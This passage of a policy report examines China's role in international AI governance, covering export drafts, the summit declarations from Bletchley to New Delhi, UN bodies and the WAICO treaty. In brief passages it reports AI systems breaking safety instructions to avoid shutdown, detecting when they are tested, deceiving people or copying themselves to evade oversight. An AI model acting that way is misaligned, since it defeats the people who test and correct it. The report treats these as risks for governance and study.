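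Some companies have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and that Alibaba published its newest flagship without the weights. Alibaba may have had commercial reasons, because a company can charge more for a model that customers cannot download. Under the draft, a foreign government would probably need Beijing's permission to run a closed model of this size on its own servers, but not to use it through Alibaba's website. For closed models, the draft therefore favours the kind of dependence that China warns other countries about.

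### What would block a safety agreement?

A modest agreement between the two sides might require each government to have its most capable models tested for the risk of loss of control and for whether they can help with weapons or hacking, and to warn the other governments of serious accidents.

The dispute over values need not prevent the two sides from agreeing on AI safety. Whether a model can help someone make nerve gas does not depend on a country's political system, and both sides already accept that governments will apply common principles in their own ways. The dispute would become an obstacle if the G7 insisted on a clause about democratic values, or if China wanted "safety" to include political content.

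The argument about who decides should not prevent a deal either, because governments would sign it in any case. Both sides also want more common ground on testing. China's position paper calls for global standards for assessing the risks of large models, and the G7 ministers want to make different risk assessments easier to compare. Checking compliance would be difficult. A promise to test is worth little if no outsider can see the results, and it is hard to imagine Beijing or Washington letting foreign inspectors into their leading laboratories. Daws sees little political support for an international agency to evaluate models before release, but thinks there may be room for an independent body to monitor dangers afterwards, including modified open models and systems that deceive people or try to copy themselves.

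Access is the most serious obstacle. Test results can reveal how to misuse a model or how far ahead its developer is, and the Chinese and US governments now treat such information as a national security matter. China might also ask for looser chip controls in return for its cooperation, which Washington would be unlikely to accept. Sharing accident warnings is more realistic than sharing test results, because a government can report that a model broke out of its test environment without handing over the model or explaining how to build one.

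The two sides could easily agree on a general statement in favour of responsible openness, since both have more or less written one already. A binding limit on publishing model weights would be much harder to agree on. It would restrict Chinese companies more than the leading American ones, which mostly keep their best models closed. Even so, the two sides are closer than they were in 2023. With the October draft, Beijing has accepted that some AI capabilities are too dangerous to export, but the draft exempts published technology, so it is unclear whether it would stop a company from posting such a model online.

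## What did China sign at the AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi?

China has endorsed the main declaration at three of the four AI summits: Bletchley Park in 2023, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. It is not listed on the ministerial statement from Seoul in 2024. The United States and the United Kingdom have also endorsed three of the four, all but the Paris declaration. None of the texts is a treaty, although journalists usually call the governments that endorsed them "signatories".

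### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's decision to invite China caused a row in Britain's governing Conservative Party. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, asked for the invitation to be withdrawn, arguing that Beijing treats AI as a means of state control. Sunak answered in a speech days before the summit that no serious strategy for AI could leave out a leading AI power. The United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China two weeks before the summit, yet it attended and endorsed the same declaration as China.

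Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, represented China at Bletchley. The UK government (2023) emphasized that both the United States and China were among the 28 countries that, with the EU, agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day.

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is remarkably direct about frontier AI for a document that China endorsed. In it, governments warn of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They worry most about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they include "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks. Rebecca Arcesati doubted that Xi meant this kind of risk when he spoke of loss of control in 2026. Chinese diplomats had accepted a sentence about it almost three years earlier, although agreeing to someone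 else's sentence is weaker evidence than writing one.

Governments committed to much less in the declaration than its warnings might suggest. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own risk-based policies, support a research network and meet again in 2024. Those policies could differ according to "national circumstances", a phrase Chinese officials often use. The firmest language is about developers, who have a "particularly strong responsibility" to test powerful systems. Governments also welcomed help for developing countries to build their AI capacity, so the text offered Beijing something besides safety.

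On the second day a smaller group discussed how to test new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as the G7 countries, the EU, Australia, South Korea, Singapore and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Neither China, which had helped describe the danger the day before, nor any Chinese company is on the list.

### Seoul, May 2024

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second summit, which produced a leaders' declaration, a ministerial statement and a set of company commitments.

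The leaders' declaration came first, on 21 May. The UK government (2024) published it on behalf of ten countries and the EU, the same governments that had taken part in the testing session at Bletchley. The likeliest explanation for China's absence is therefore that it was not invited, and it would be wrong to count this as a refusal.

China attended the ministerial session a day later but did not sign the statement. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed it, including the whole G7, and the hosts gave no reason why China did not. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says that Chinese officials, academics, companies and civil society attended in person and that China "engaged" in the safety discussions. It does not name the head of the Chinese delegation.

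This was the most demanding text on frontier AI that governments have agreed at any of the summits. Ministers committed to developing shared thresholds for the levels of capability at which a model would pose severe risks without mitigation. Their examples were a model that could meaningfully help a terrorist group make chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or by copying and adapting itself. They did not set any thresholds, but promised to work on proposals with companies and researchers and to discuss them before the Paris summit.

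The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) does not list China, Brazil or Ireland, though all three had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Ireland's absence probably doesn't mean that it objects to limits on bioweapons. But China's absence was more likely to be deliberate, because its officials were in the talks and it is one of the two countries where most frontier models are built.

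### What the companies promised

The company commitments went further than either government text. On the opening day in Seoul, the UK government announced that 16 companies, including the Beijing developer Zhipu, had agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure severe risks and what level of risk it would consider unacceptable.

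The Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI also joined the Seoul commitments on 7 February 2025, a few days before the Paris summit, as MLex (2025) reported. By then 17 companies had signed the domestic pledge of December 2024, which the Carnegie Endowment found closely resembled the Seoul commitments. Both include tests for severe threats, openness about what a model can and cannot do, and an internal structure for managing security.

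The Chinese companies were slow to follow through. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of company frameworks, still included Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI among those that had not published one. It put Mistral of France, Inflection AI of the United States and a state-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates in the same group. DeepSeek did not join the commitments in Seoul or just before Paris.

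### Paris, February 2025

China sent a more senior delegation to Paris than to Bletchley. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing attended as Xi's special representative, alongside the vice minister of science and technology. Chinese institutions also used the week to launch CnAISDA.

The Canadian prime minister's office published the first official list of endorsers with the text. It has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, and includes China and five G7 members: Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan. TechCentral.ie's *More than 60 countries sign AI declaration at Paris summit* (2025) put the number of countries at 61 a few days later, perhaps by counting the two organisations and a late arrival.

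The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) led with the absence of the United States from the list of signatories and also noted the United Kingdom's absence. The two governments had different reasons. Vice President J.D. Vance had used the summit to warn against heavy regulation of AI. The British government, which had just spent two years promoting work on frontier risk, said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

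Britain's criticism of the text had some merit. Endorsers praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "noted" the voluntary commitments made there, but they did not mention frontier AI, weapons, loss of control or the thresholds that ministers had promised to discuss before Paris. The only AI risk they specifically promised to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity", roughly the spread of false or manipulated content. Most of the statement is about access to AI, jobs, energy use, open models and avoiding market concentration.

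Much of this suited Beijing. The endorsers supported helping poorer countries and recommitted themselves to the UN's Global Dialogue and scientific panel. They also listed the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai among the next milestones.

More surprisingly, China also endorsed a call for AI that is "human rights based" and accepted a mention of the Hiroshima AI Process among existing initiatives. Despite a real dispute over values, Chinese officials are evidently willing to endorse such words in a text that creates no obligations.

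### New Delhi, February 2026

India formally invited China to its AI Impact Summit in late 2025. A Chinese expert quoted in Global Times' *India invites China to AI summit, eyes balance between global tech powers* (2025) described the invitation as part of India's effort to balance between the big technology powers. The two countries are rivals with a disputed border, but relations had been improving since Prime Minister Narendra Modi visited China in August 2025. India's consul general in Shanghai called China's acceptance a sign of "growing positive momentum", according to NDTV's *China joins India's AI Impact Summit, signalling thaw in tech diplomacy*.

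Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, led China's delegation to the New Delhi summit. In *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, Perrigo (2026) described China as "all but absent". *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), by the Washington research institute IAPS, also found the Chinese delegation smaller and quieter than in Paris. Chen restated existing positions and did not mention WAICO, although its founding was only five months away.

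The timing may explain much of this, since the summit fell in the week of the Chinese New Year. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* cites a complaint by Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, that the dates kept important people away. China was more involved in the drafting than the size of its delegation suggested. I-AIIG (2026), an institute at Tsinghua University, reports that its vice dean, Liang Zheng, took part in several rounds of preparatory talks and made detailed recommendations on the final documents.

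The declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) imposes no requirements. It has seven themes, from science to skills, and under each one the governments acknowledge a charter, platform or set of principles that is labelled voluntary. The section on "Secure and Trusted AI" recommends "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the declaration, although the series began as the AI Safety Summit.

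The companies' promises had weakened too. In New Delhi, AI developers agreed to share anonymised data on how people use their products and to test them better in more languages. IAPS calls this a retreat from Seoul, where companies had promised to define intolerable risks and stay below them. It adds that the Seoul commitments have had limited practical effect.

China and the United States had both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration when it came out on 21 February, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). A day earlier, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, had said, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

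Press counts of the endorsers differ mainly because the list kept growing. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations on 21 February, which other reports give as 88. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported the new total of 91 on 24 February. The ministry's list now has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

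### Who endorsed what

| Summit | Text | China | US | UK | Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Yes | Yes | Yes | All five |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Chair's statement on safety testing | Not listed | Listed | Listed | All five listed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders' declaration | No | Yes | Yes | All five |
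| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministerial statement | No, though it attended | Yes | Yes | All five |
| Paris, February 2025 | Summit statement | Yes | No | No | All five |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Yes | Yes | Yes | All five |

The five remaining G7 members have backed everything. In Paris they were on the same side as China, and the G7 itself was split.

### Does China avoid duties on frontier risk?

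China endorsed the Bletchley declaration, which is mostly about frontier risk. Its choices at Seoul, Paris and New Delhi are consistent with a pattern of endorsing texts about development and holding back when governments take on duties about frontier AI, but Bletchley does not fit that pattern easily.

China may be willing to name the dangers of AI but unwilling to help set a common limit that models should not cross. Governments at Bletchley only described the risks, whereas in Seoul they set out to agree on when a risk becomes severe. None of China's own general texts since 2023 sets such a limit either. But this reading depends on China's absence from a single list of signatories, the one in Seoul, and there is no public explanation for that absence.

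Zhipu's signature is also evidence against the idea that Beijing objected to thresholds. The company promised to set thresholds for itself and to stop if it could not stay below them, which is stricter than anything the ministers agreed. Chinese developers need the goodwill of their regulators, so Zhipu is unlikely to have joined a list announced by two foreign governments against Beijing's wishes. Seventeen companies later made similar promises in China, with a research body of the industry ministry closely involved. If Beijing objected to something in Seoul, it probably objected less to thresholds than to having governments negotiate them in a group built around the G7, whose leaders had met without China the day before.

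The later endorsements are easier to explain, because the texts changed and China hardly had to change its position. Britain and South Korea, both American allies, ran the first two summits. France ran the third with India as co-organiser, and India ran the fourth. The number of endorsing countries rose from 28 at Bletchley to 58 in Paris and 90 in New Delhi. The new endorsers included many developing countries that wanted access to AI more than rules for frontier laboratories, and the hosts wrote texts to suit them. By 2026 the texts covered open-source AI, affordable computing and "respecting national sovereignty", all familiar from Chinese documents.

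The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration a day after rejecting global governance, which is the best evidence that dilution mattered. Washington found nothing in the text that it needed to refuse. China's endorsement of the same text is therefore very weak evidence that Beijing takes AI safety seriously, and equally weak evidence that it doesn't.

Britain declined to sign the Paris statement partly because it contained too little on security, then endorsed the New Delhi statement, which contained even less. Governments endorse summit texts for reasons that have little to do with the wording, such as courtesy to the host or reluctance to be the only one not signing. China presumably does the same, and in New Delhi it also had a relationship with India to repair.

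### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, back to back with AI for Good, the annual summit of the UN's telecommunications agency. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) lists two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and "trustworthy, responsible and safe" use. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, is leading the preparations, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

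Little is known about China's plans for Geneva. Geneva should suit China better than Bletchley or Seoul did, since Switzerland belongs to neither the G7 nor the EU and the city hosts many UN agencies. China can also take its proposals to the UN's Global Dialogue, which meets in New York a month earlier, and to the annual conference in Shanghai, which usually follows in July.

The Seoul summit left open whether China objects to the thresholds themselves or to who sets them. Switzerland could settle this by reviving the work on thresholds and including Chinese officials in the drafting from the start, since China would then have to show which it objects to. The United States might well refuse before China had to do so.

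## What does China do at the United Nations?

At the United Nations, China works mostly on AI capacity building. It also supports the two AI bodies the UN has created since 2025, a panel of scientists and a forum for governments, and has proposed a global system for testing large models. Nothing China has backed there so far requires developers to make their models safer.

### Why Beijing calls the UN the "main channel"

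Chinese officials often use the phrase. Ma Zhaoxu, the deputy foreign minister, used it in July 2025 with Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Meets with U.N. Under-Secretary-General*, 2025). Xi Jinping gave the UN only an "important role" in his speech a year later, just after the signing of the WAICO agreement, which could have looked like a demotion. But Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, soon called the UN "the main channel and the main platform" at a briefing for more than 70 countries and international organisations, and said WAICO would complement its work, China Daily (2026) reported.

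China's official argument for working through the UN is that it includes everyone. In a June 2026 white paper on global governance, the Chinese government asked countries to uphold an international system with the UN at its core "instead of reinventing the wheel", but it founded a new organisation a month later.

China also has practical reasons to prefer the UN. Other countries can't exclude it there, as the G7 does, and it has a permanent seat and a veto on the Security Council. It usually sides with the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that often speaks as "the Group of 77 and China". On AI, many of those countries want what China is offering. The *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) from the South Centre, a think tank that developing countries run together, calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the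 Global South.

China has built a following among UN members on AI capacity building. With Zambia, it chairs a group of interested members that has held four open meetings and three workshops in China in two years, according to CNIPA's *China Calls for Stronger Intl Cooperation on AI*. The workshops brought together nearly 200 representatives of member states, including the diplomats who negotiate UN texts on AI.

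### The two resolutions of 2024

In 2024 the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote, adopted its first two resolutions on civilian AI. The United States led the first, in March, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, and China was among its more than 120 co-sponsors. China led the second, in July, on international cooperation in capacity building. It had more than 140 co-sponsors, and the United States also supported it. Both resolutions passed without a vote.

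In the March resolution, the Assembly encouraged countries to promote testing and risk reduction before AI systems are released. It also called on governments and others not to use systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The July resolution is mostly about help for developing countries, such as training, infrastructure and joint research. In it, the Assembly also called for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment, wording that Beijing can use against American chip controls without naming them.

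The American and Chinese resolutions overlap. Both address the gap between rich and poor countries, which helped the American one win support from the Global South, and the Chinese one repeats the American phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy". Each country could easily back the other's resolution because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so neither required the United States to loosen its chip controls or China to change how it uses AI at home.

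### How the UN got a scientific panel

In September 2024, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of non-binding commitments on technology. They agreed in its AI section to create an international scientific panel and a global dialogue on governance. The General Assembly set up both with resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve for three years and produce an annual report, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington.

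The resolution passed without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointment of the panel's members, calling the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The vote was 117 to two, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian state institutions.

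China voted in favour, as did America's allies in Europe and Asia, according to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*. Canada joined an EU statement that welcomed the panel. On this question, the other G7 members were therefore closer to China than to the United States. The majority was large, but 72 of the 193 UN members did not take part in the vote.

The countries in favour wanted different things from the panel. The Chinese representative asked it to treat capacity building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. The British representative wanted the panel's members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those rules. The EU stressed scientific excellence and independence.

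Two of the 40 members of the UN's AI panel are Chinese: Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and Wang Jian, a cloud computing expert and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering (Li, 2026, *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists*). The United States and Germany also have two each, and no country has more. Nine members come from G7 countries. All panel members serve in a personal capacity, although a scientist at a Chinese state university may find it harder than most to contradict the government in public.

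### What the panel found

The panel published its first findings, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), a week before the Geneva meeting. The panel's members broadly agreed on the report as a whole, though they did not have to endorse every point.

They found no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. In laboratory tests, some systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a good test result may be misleading. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and governments mainly see the data that developers choose to share.

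The panel gave almost as much attention to inequality. It cited a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. In 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13.

Some of the findings are uncomfortable for the United States and China. The panel warned that the ability to withdraw computing support gives "coercive power", a concern that applies most obviously to the United States. It also warned that developers of open-weight models can do almost nothing to prevent misuse after release. That matters most for China, although the panel also credited such models with giving users more independence.

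The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes the panel's basic difficulty as balancing the demands of governments and scientists. Governments will trust it if it responds to their priorities, but scientists will trust it only if it is free to publish evidence that governments dislike. The first report strikes that balance fairly well, since Beijing and Washington could each object to something in it. Doing so is easier now than it will be later, because the panel has so far assessed the technology and not the conduct of particular governments.

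### Geneva, July 2026

The Global Dialogue first met on 6 and 7 July. Delegations came from 163 countries, with more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Dialogue.

China sent Li Lecheng, its minister of industry and information technology, to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance (China Electronics News' *李乐成出席联合国首届人工智能治理全球对话* (2026)). Its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke in the discussion on AI divides. Jia called for the UN to remain the main channel and for countries to focus on capacity building, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). He also defended countries' right to choose their own AI products. The ministry's summary of his remarks includes the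 hope for a secure and reliable digital future but nothing on testing models or loss of control.

The G7 members did not present a common position. The American speaker, Katie Strickland, was a senior adviser at the White House science office and much more junior than China's representative. She focused on the adoption of AI and argued that companies often understand it better than governments do, according to *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* (Richardson, 2026).

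Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, delivered the EU's statement, which covered France, Germany and Italy. In the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), Viola warned of a "race to the bottom" in which countries pursue technology at any cost. He stressed human rights and children's safety, and said recent events in frontier AI had shown that countries needed to share information promptly across borders. He also asked for the scientific panel to be free of outside pressure.

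Japan used the session on safety to promote the Hiroshima AI Process. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, Yoichi Iida, a Japanese government adviser, said Japan was comparing the Hiroshima framework with one from Southeast Asia and had found many more similarities than gaps. Iida thought other countries and regions could compare their frameworks in the same way. The Hiroshima code and China's AI Safety Governance Framework would be good candidates for such a comparison, since they name most of the same risks.

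### Did governments put safety second?

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technology, helped to run the UN Global Dialogue in Geneva. Its *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) confirms that governments put capacity building first in the consultations before the meeting, while most other groups put safety first.

The result suits China, but it does not show that governments consider safety unimportant or that they agree with China about what to build. Most UN members are developing countries, so a ranking by governments will reflect those countries' needs more than the G7's. The other groups are not a representative sample of world opinion either, because anyone interested could send a submission. But they were not a Western lobby, since more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and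 civil society sent more than any other group, according to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

Capacity building and safety also overlap, so how much China's training offers would improve safety depends on what they cover. The scientific panel found that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data. A government without its own testers may not discover this until people are using the model. Training those testers would be both capacity building and safety work, whereas a course on using AI in farming would do little for safety.

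The co-chairs' summary leans towards the governments' priorities. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw agreement emerging: the promise of AI for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. Loss of control, weapons and the testing of frontier models are not among them. But Richardson reports that several leaders in Geneva warned of AI systems that improve themselves, and argued that only the UN had the legitimacy to stop AI from crossing dangerous thresholds.

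### A global test for large models

Two weeks after Geneva, China submitted its position paper on cyber governance to another UN body, the Global Mechanism on information technology and international security. The Mechanism deals with how states behave in cyberspace and was holding its first full meeting in New York. *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) presented "digital sovereignty" as a new principle to follow the "cyber sovereignty" that China had promoted for years. Cyber sovereignty mainly supports a government's right to control the internet within its borders. Digital sovereignty adds a right to choose foreign technology, including AI, without pressure from another power.

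The paper's most concrete safety proposal is a global system of standards for testing large AI models and assessing their level of risk. Its scope is unclear. The English text from the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs refers to the "risk levels of AI large models", while Global Times describes them as cybersecurity risk levels. The narrower reading fits the rest of the paper, which is about cyberattacks, and the same sentence also calls for AI to be a "shield for cybersecurity". If that reading is right, the standards would cover a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, but not necessarily its ability to help make a biological weapon or resist being shut down.

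Even the narrower version would be useful. Developers now test hacking skills in different ways, so a buyer cannot easily compare a Chinese model with an American one. A shared scale would also make it easier to agree on when a model is too dangerous to publish. However, China does not propose such a limit in the paper, or specify who would run the tests, whether the results would be public or what would happen to a model that did badly.

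The paper also asks states not to sabotage one another's critical infrastructure, from power and transport to the defence industry. Western governments will find it hard to believe this request is sincere, because the United States and its allies have accused Chinese state-backed hackers of breaking into American infrastructure. Beijing denies this and accuses Washington of similar attacks. A shared test for AI models would not settle that dispute, but it might be easier to agree on because neither side would have to admit to past attacks.

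### The telecommunication union and technical standards

Chinese officials and companies have long worked in the technical bodies where such a test might be developed. The Chinese engineer Houlin Zhao led the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) from 2015 to 2022, before the American Doreen Bogdan-Martin took over. The ITU includes 194 member states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations, so Chinese companies can work on its standards directly.

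An ITU standard is voluntary, but it can become hard to avoid once governments write it into their laws or buy only products that meet it. This is especially likely in countries that lack the staff to write their own standards. Influence in standards bodies also helps companies commercially, because a company whose methods become the standard has to change less than its rivals.

China's latest move came at the ITU's AI for Good summit, which began in Geneva on the second day of the Dialogue. According to Tanner and colleagues, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology made its call for shared testing there, as part of an initiative on "Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems". A workshop at the same summit built on an ITU study group's work on benchmarking.

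The initiative could put China's call for a global testing system into practice, but launching it at a UN event did not make it a UN standard. Its value for safety depends on whether the academy's partners share evaluations that test for dangerous abilities and behaviour. If they share only evaluations that help buyers compare models on tasks such as coding or translation, the initiative will do more for Chinese exports than for safety.

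Countries also develop AI standards outside the ITU. The main international committee for this work belongs jointly to the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, neither of which is part of the UN. The committee held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018, and an American organisation runs its secretariat. China and the G7 countries have worked together there for years, mostly on terminology, risk management and other subjects that attract little political attention.

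Agreeing on standards is hard even without political rivalry. At the Geneva session on safety, Syed Ahmed of the Indian company Infosys said his company had tried to use AI to match up different countries' rules, but ran into trouble with words such as "transparency". In one international standard, Ahmed said, it means that a model's decisions should be explainable, while the EU's AI Act requires a company to provide evidence such as system logs, so a company could satisfy one rule and fail the other.

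Washington's objection is more basic, because the Trump administration does not want international organisations to have authority over AI standards that China and Russia could help to shape, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). That objection leaves some room for cooperation on specific harms. But American officials are unlikely to accept a global test organised by a Chinese ministry's research body, and a global test would mean little without the United States, which has most of the leading models.

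### Does legitimacy make anyone safer?

The UN gives countries a say in rules that will affect them, which the G7 cannot do. This also helps with safety, because governments are more likely to apply a standard they helped write, and dangerous models can spread to countries outside small groups like the G7. The scientific panel also gives poorer countries an assessment of the risks that does not come from a company or a rival power. Gill, the UN envoy, argued at Fu's briefing that the UN should remain the "inclusive home" for AI governance.

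The new bodies' weakness is that neither can require anything. The panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, and the Dialogue ends with a summary by its chairs. Before the first session, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) warned that the Dialogue must not become two days of scripted national statements. Specialists at a meeting that Tanner and colleagues organised in July thought the discussion had remained abstract, though several saw it as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. They doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much of substance unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems.

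Neither China's position paper nor Jia's remarks in Geneva call for inspections, penalties or a duty to stop developing a dangerous model. Fu warned at his briefing that too much regulation would stifle innovation, but he also said that leaving companies entirely free would expose societies to danger. When journalists asked in September about calls from American technology leaders to slow AI development, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control, and that no single country or company could solve the problem alone (Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026)). In Xinhua's account, he took no position on a slowdown.

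The G7 code is voluntary too, and the United States opposes even the UN's discussions, so it would be unfair to blame only the UN or China for the lack of binding rules. Still, China gives up very little by using the UN as its main channel. It can support a universal process, and gain goodwill from developing countries, without accepting outside checks on its own laboratories. The United States would probably block such checks if China wanted them, but China has not proposed any for it to reject.

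China could take a modest further step at the next session, in New York in May 2027. Costa Rica has proposed that countries first agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and ways to test models in many languages, and then work towards recognising one another's tests. This would not require a treaty or a new agency. China already grades risks in its own framework and says it wants a global testing system, so it could start by publishing the tests its regulators use for hacking and loss of control.

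## What has China built through WAICO, BRICS and other groups of states?

China's largest diplomatic project on AI is WAICO, the organisation in Shanghai whose founding agreement 38 states had signed by November 2026. Its members have promised to cooperate, mostly on training, technology and standards, but have made no promise to restrict what developers may build. China also promotes its views through BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a security and economic group of ten states in Asia and eastern Europe. The United States belongs to neither group, but it does belong to the G20 and APEC, whose statements contain much less of China's language.

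### From proposal to treaty in a year

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at the Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) presented it as part of an effort to make AI governance more open, inclusive and equitable. Xi Jinping raised the idea at the APEC summit in Gyeongju, South Korea, that November, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

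For almost a year, no government formally announced that it would join WAICO, until 29 signed at once on 16 July 2026, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan each sent a deputy prime minister, and Russia sent a deputy head of President Vladimir Putin's office.

Eight more states signed two weeks later. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while the other six signed through their diplomats in China. A 38th state had signed by November.

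Chinese state media call WAICO the first global intergovernmental organisation for AI. That is fair if it means the first with its own treaty, since governments set up the Global Partnership on AI in 2020 without one. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes WAICO as a counterpart to that partnership for developing countries.

### What the members agreed to do

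Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has reviewed the agreement article by article. Article 2 gives the organisation four purposes: (1) to develop AI that puts people first and is available to all, (2) to widen cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment, (3) to narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that lack it, and (4) to address the risks of AI together while promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". The UN resolution that the United States led in 2024 uses the same adjectives, except for "ethical".

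Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI and gives it six functions:

- matching members that need AI technology with members that can supply it;
- cooperating on capacity building;
- aligning development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and sharing good practice;
- cooperating on research and encouraging open-source AI;
- promoting global AI governance and convergence with the UN's work;
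- cooperating with other international organisations.

Safety is therefore one of WAICO's purposes, but none of its functions is devoted to it. According to Magliveras, members have no duty to test a model before release or report an accident, and the organisation has no power to inspect a laboratory. SESEC lists three priorities for WAICO's early work, none of which is safety: capacity building, matching supply with demand, and helping the UN play a larger role.

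WAICO's third function, on rules and standards, is the most likely to affect safety. According to Caixin Global, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked in Shanghai for governance standards that countries would recognise across borders, covering how to test models, identify risks and assign liability. WAICO could work on such standards without changing its agreement.

WAICO's members would probably start from Chinese texts when writing AI rules, since few have the staff to draft their own from scratch. China's AI Safety Governance Framework would give them a good list of frontier risks, including some that the G7 code leaves out, but China's binding rules would mostly give them a system for controlling content. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will lead to "genuine pluralism" or to the adoption of Chinese standards by default.

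Magliveras raises the more ambitious possibility that WAICO might produce binding law, perhaps as binding principles, and then bring it to the UN, because the UN's current work on AI cannot produce any. The functions in Article 3 are a weak basis for that. Members agreed to align their rules, build consensus and share practices, which they can do while keeping their own laws. It is also unclear why China would want binding rules from WAICO when it has not proposed any at the UN.

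### Votes and money

WAICO's two organs are the Council, which includes all members and makes the decisions, and the Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council elects a chairperson at its annual session, "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution", and can set up working groups and admit observers.

The Council can make decisions only when two-thirds of the members are present. They should try to reach consensus, and if they fail, a proposal needs the votes of two-thirds of the members "present and voting". Magliveras describes no veto or extra votes for China.

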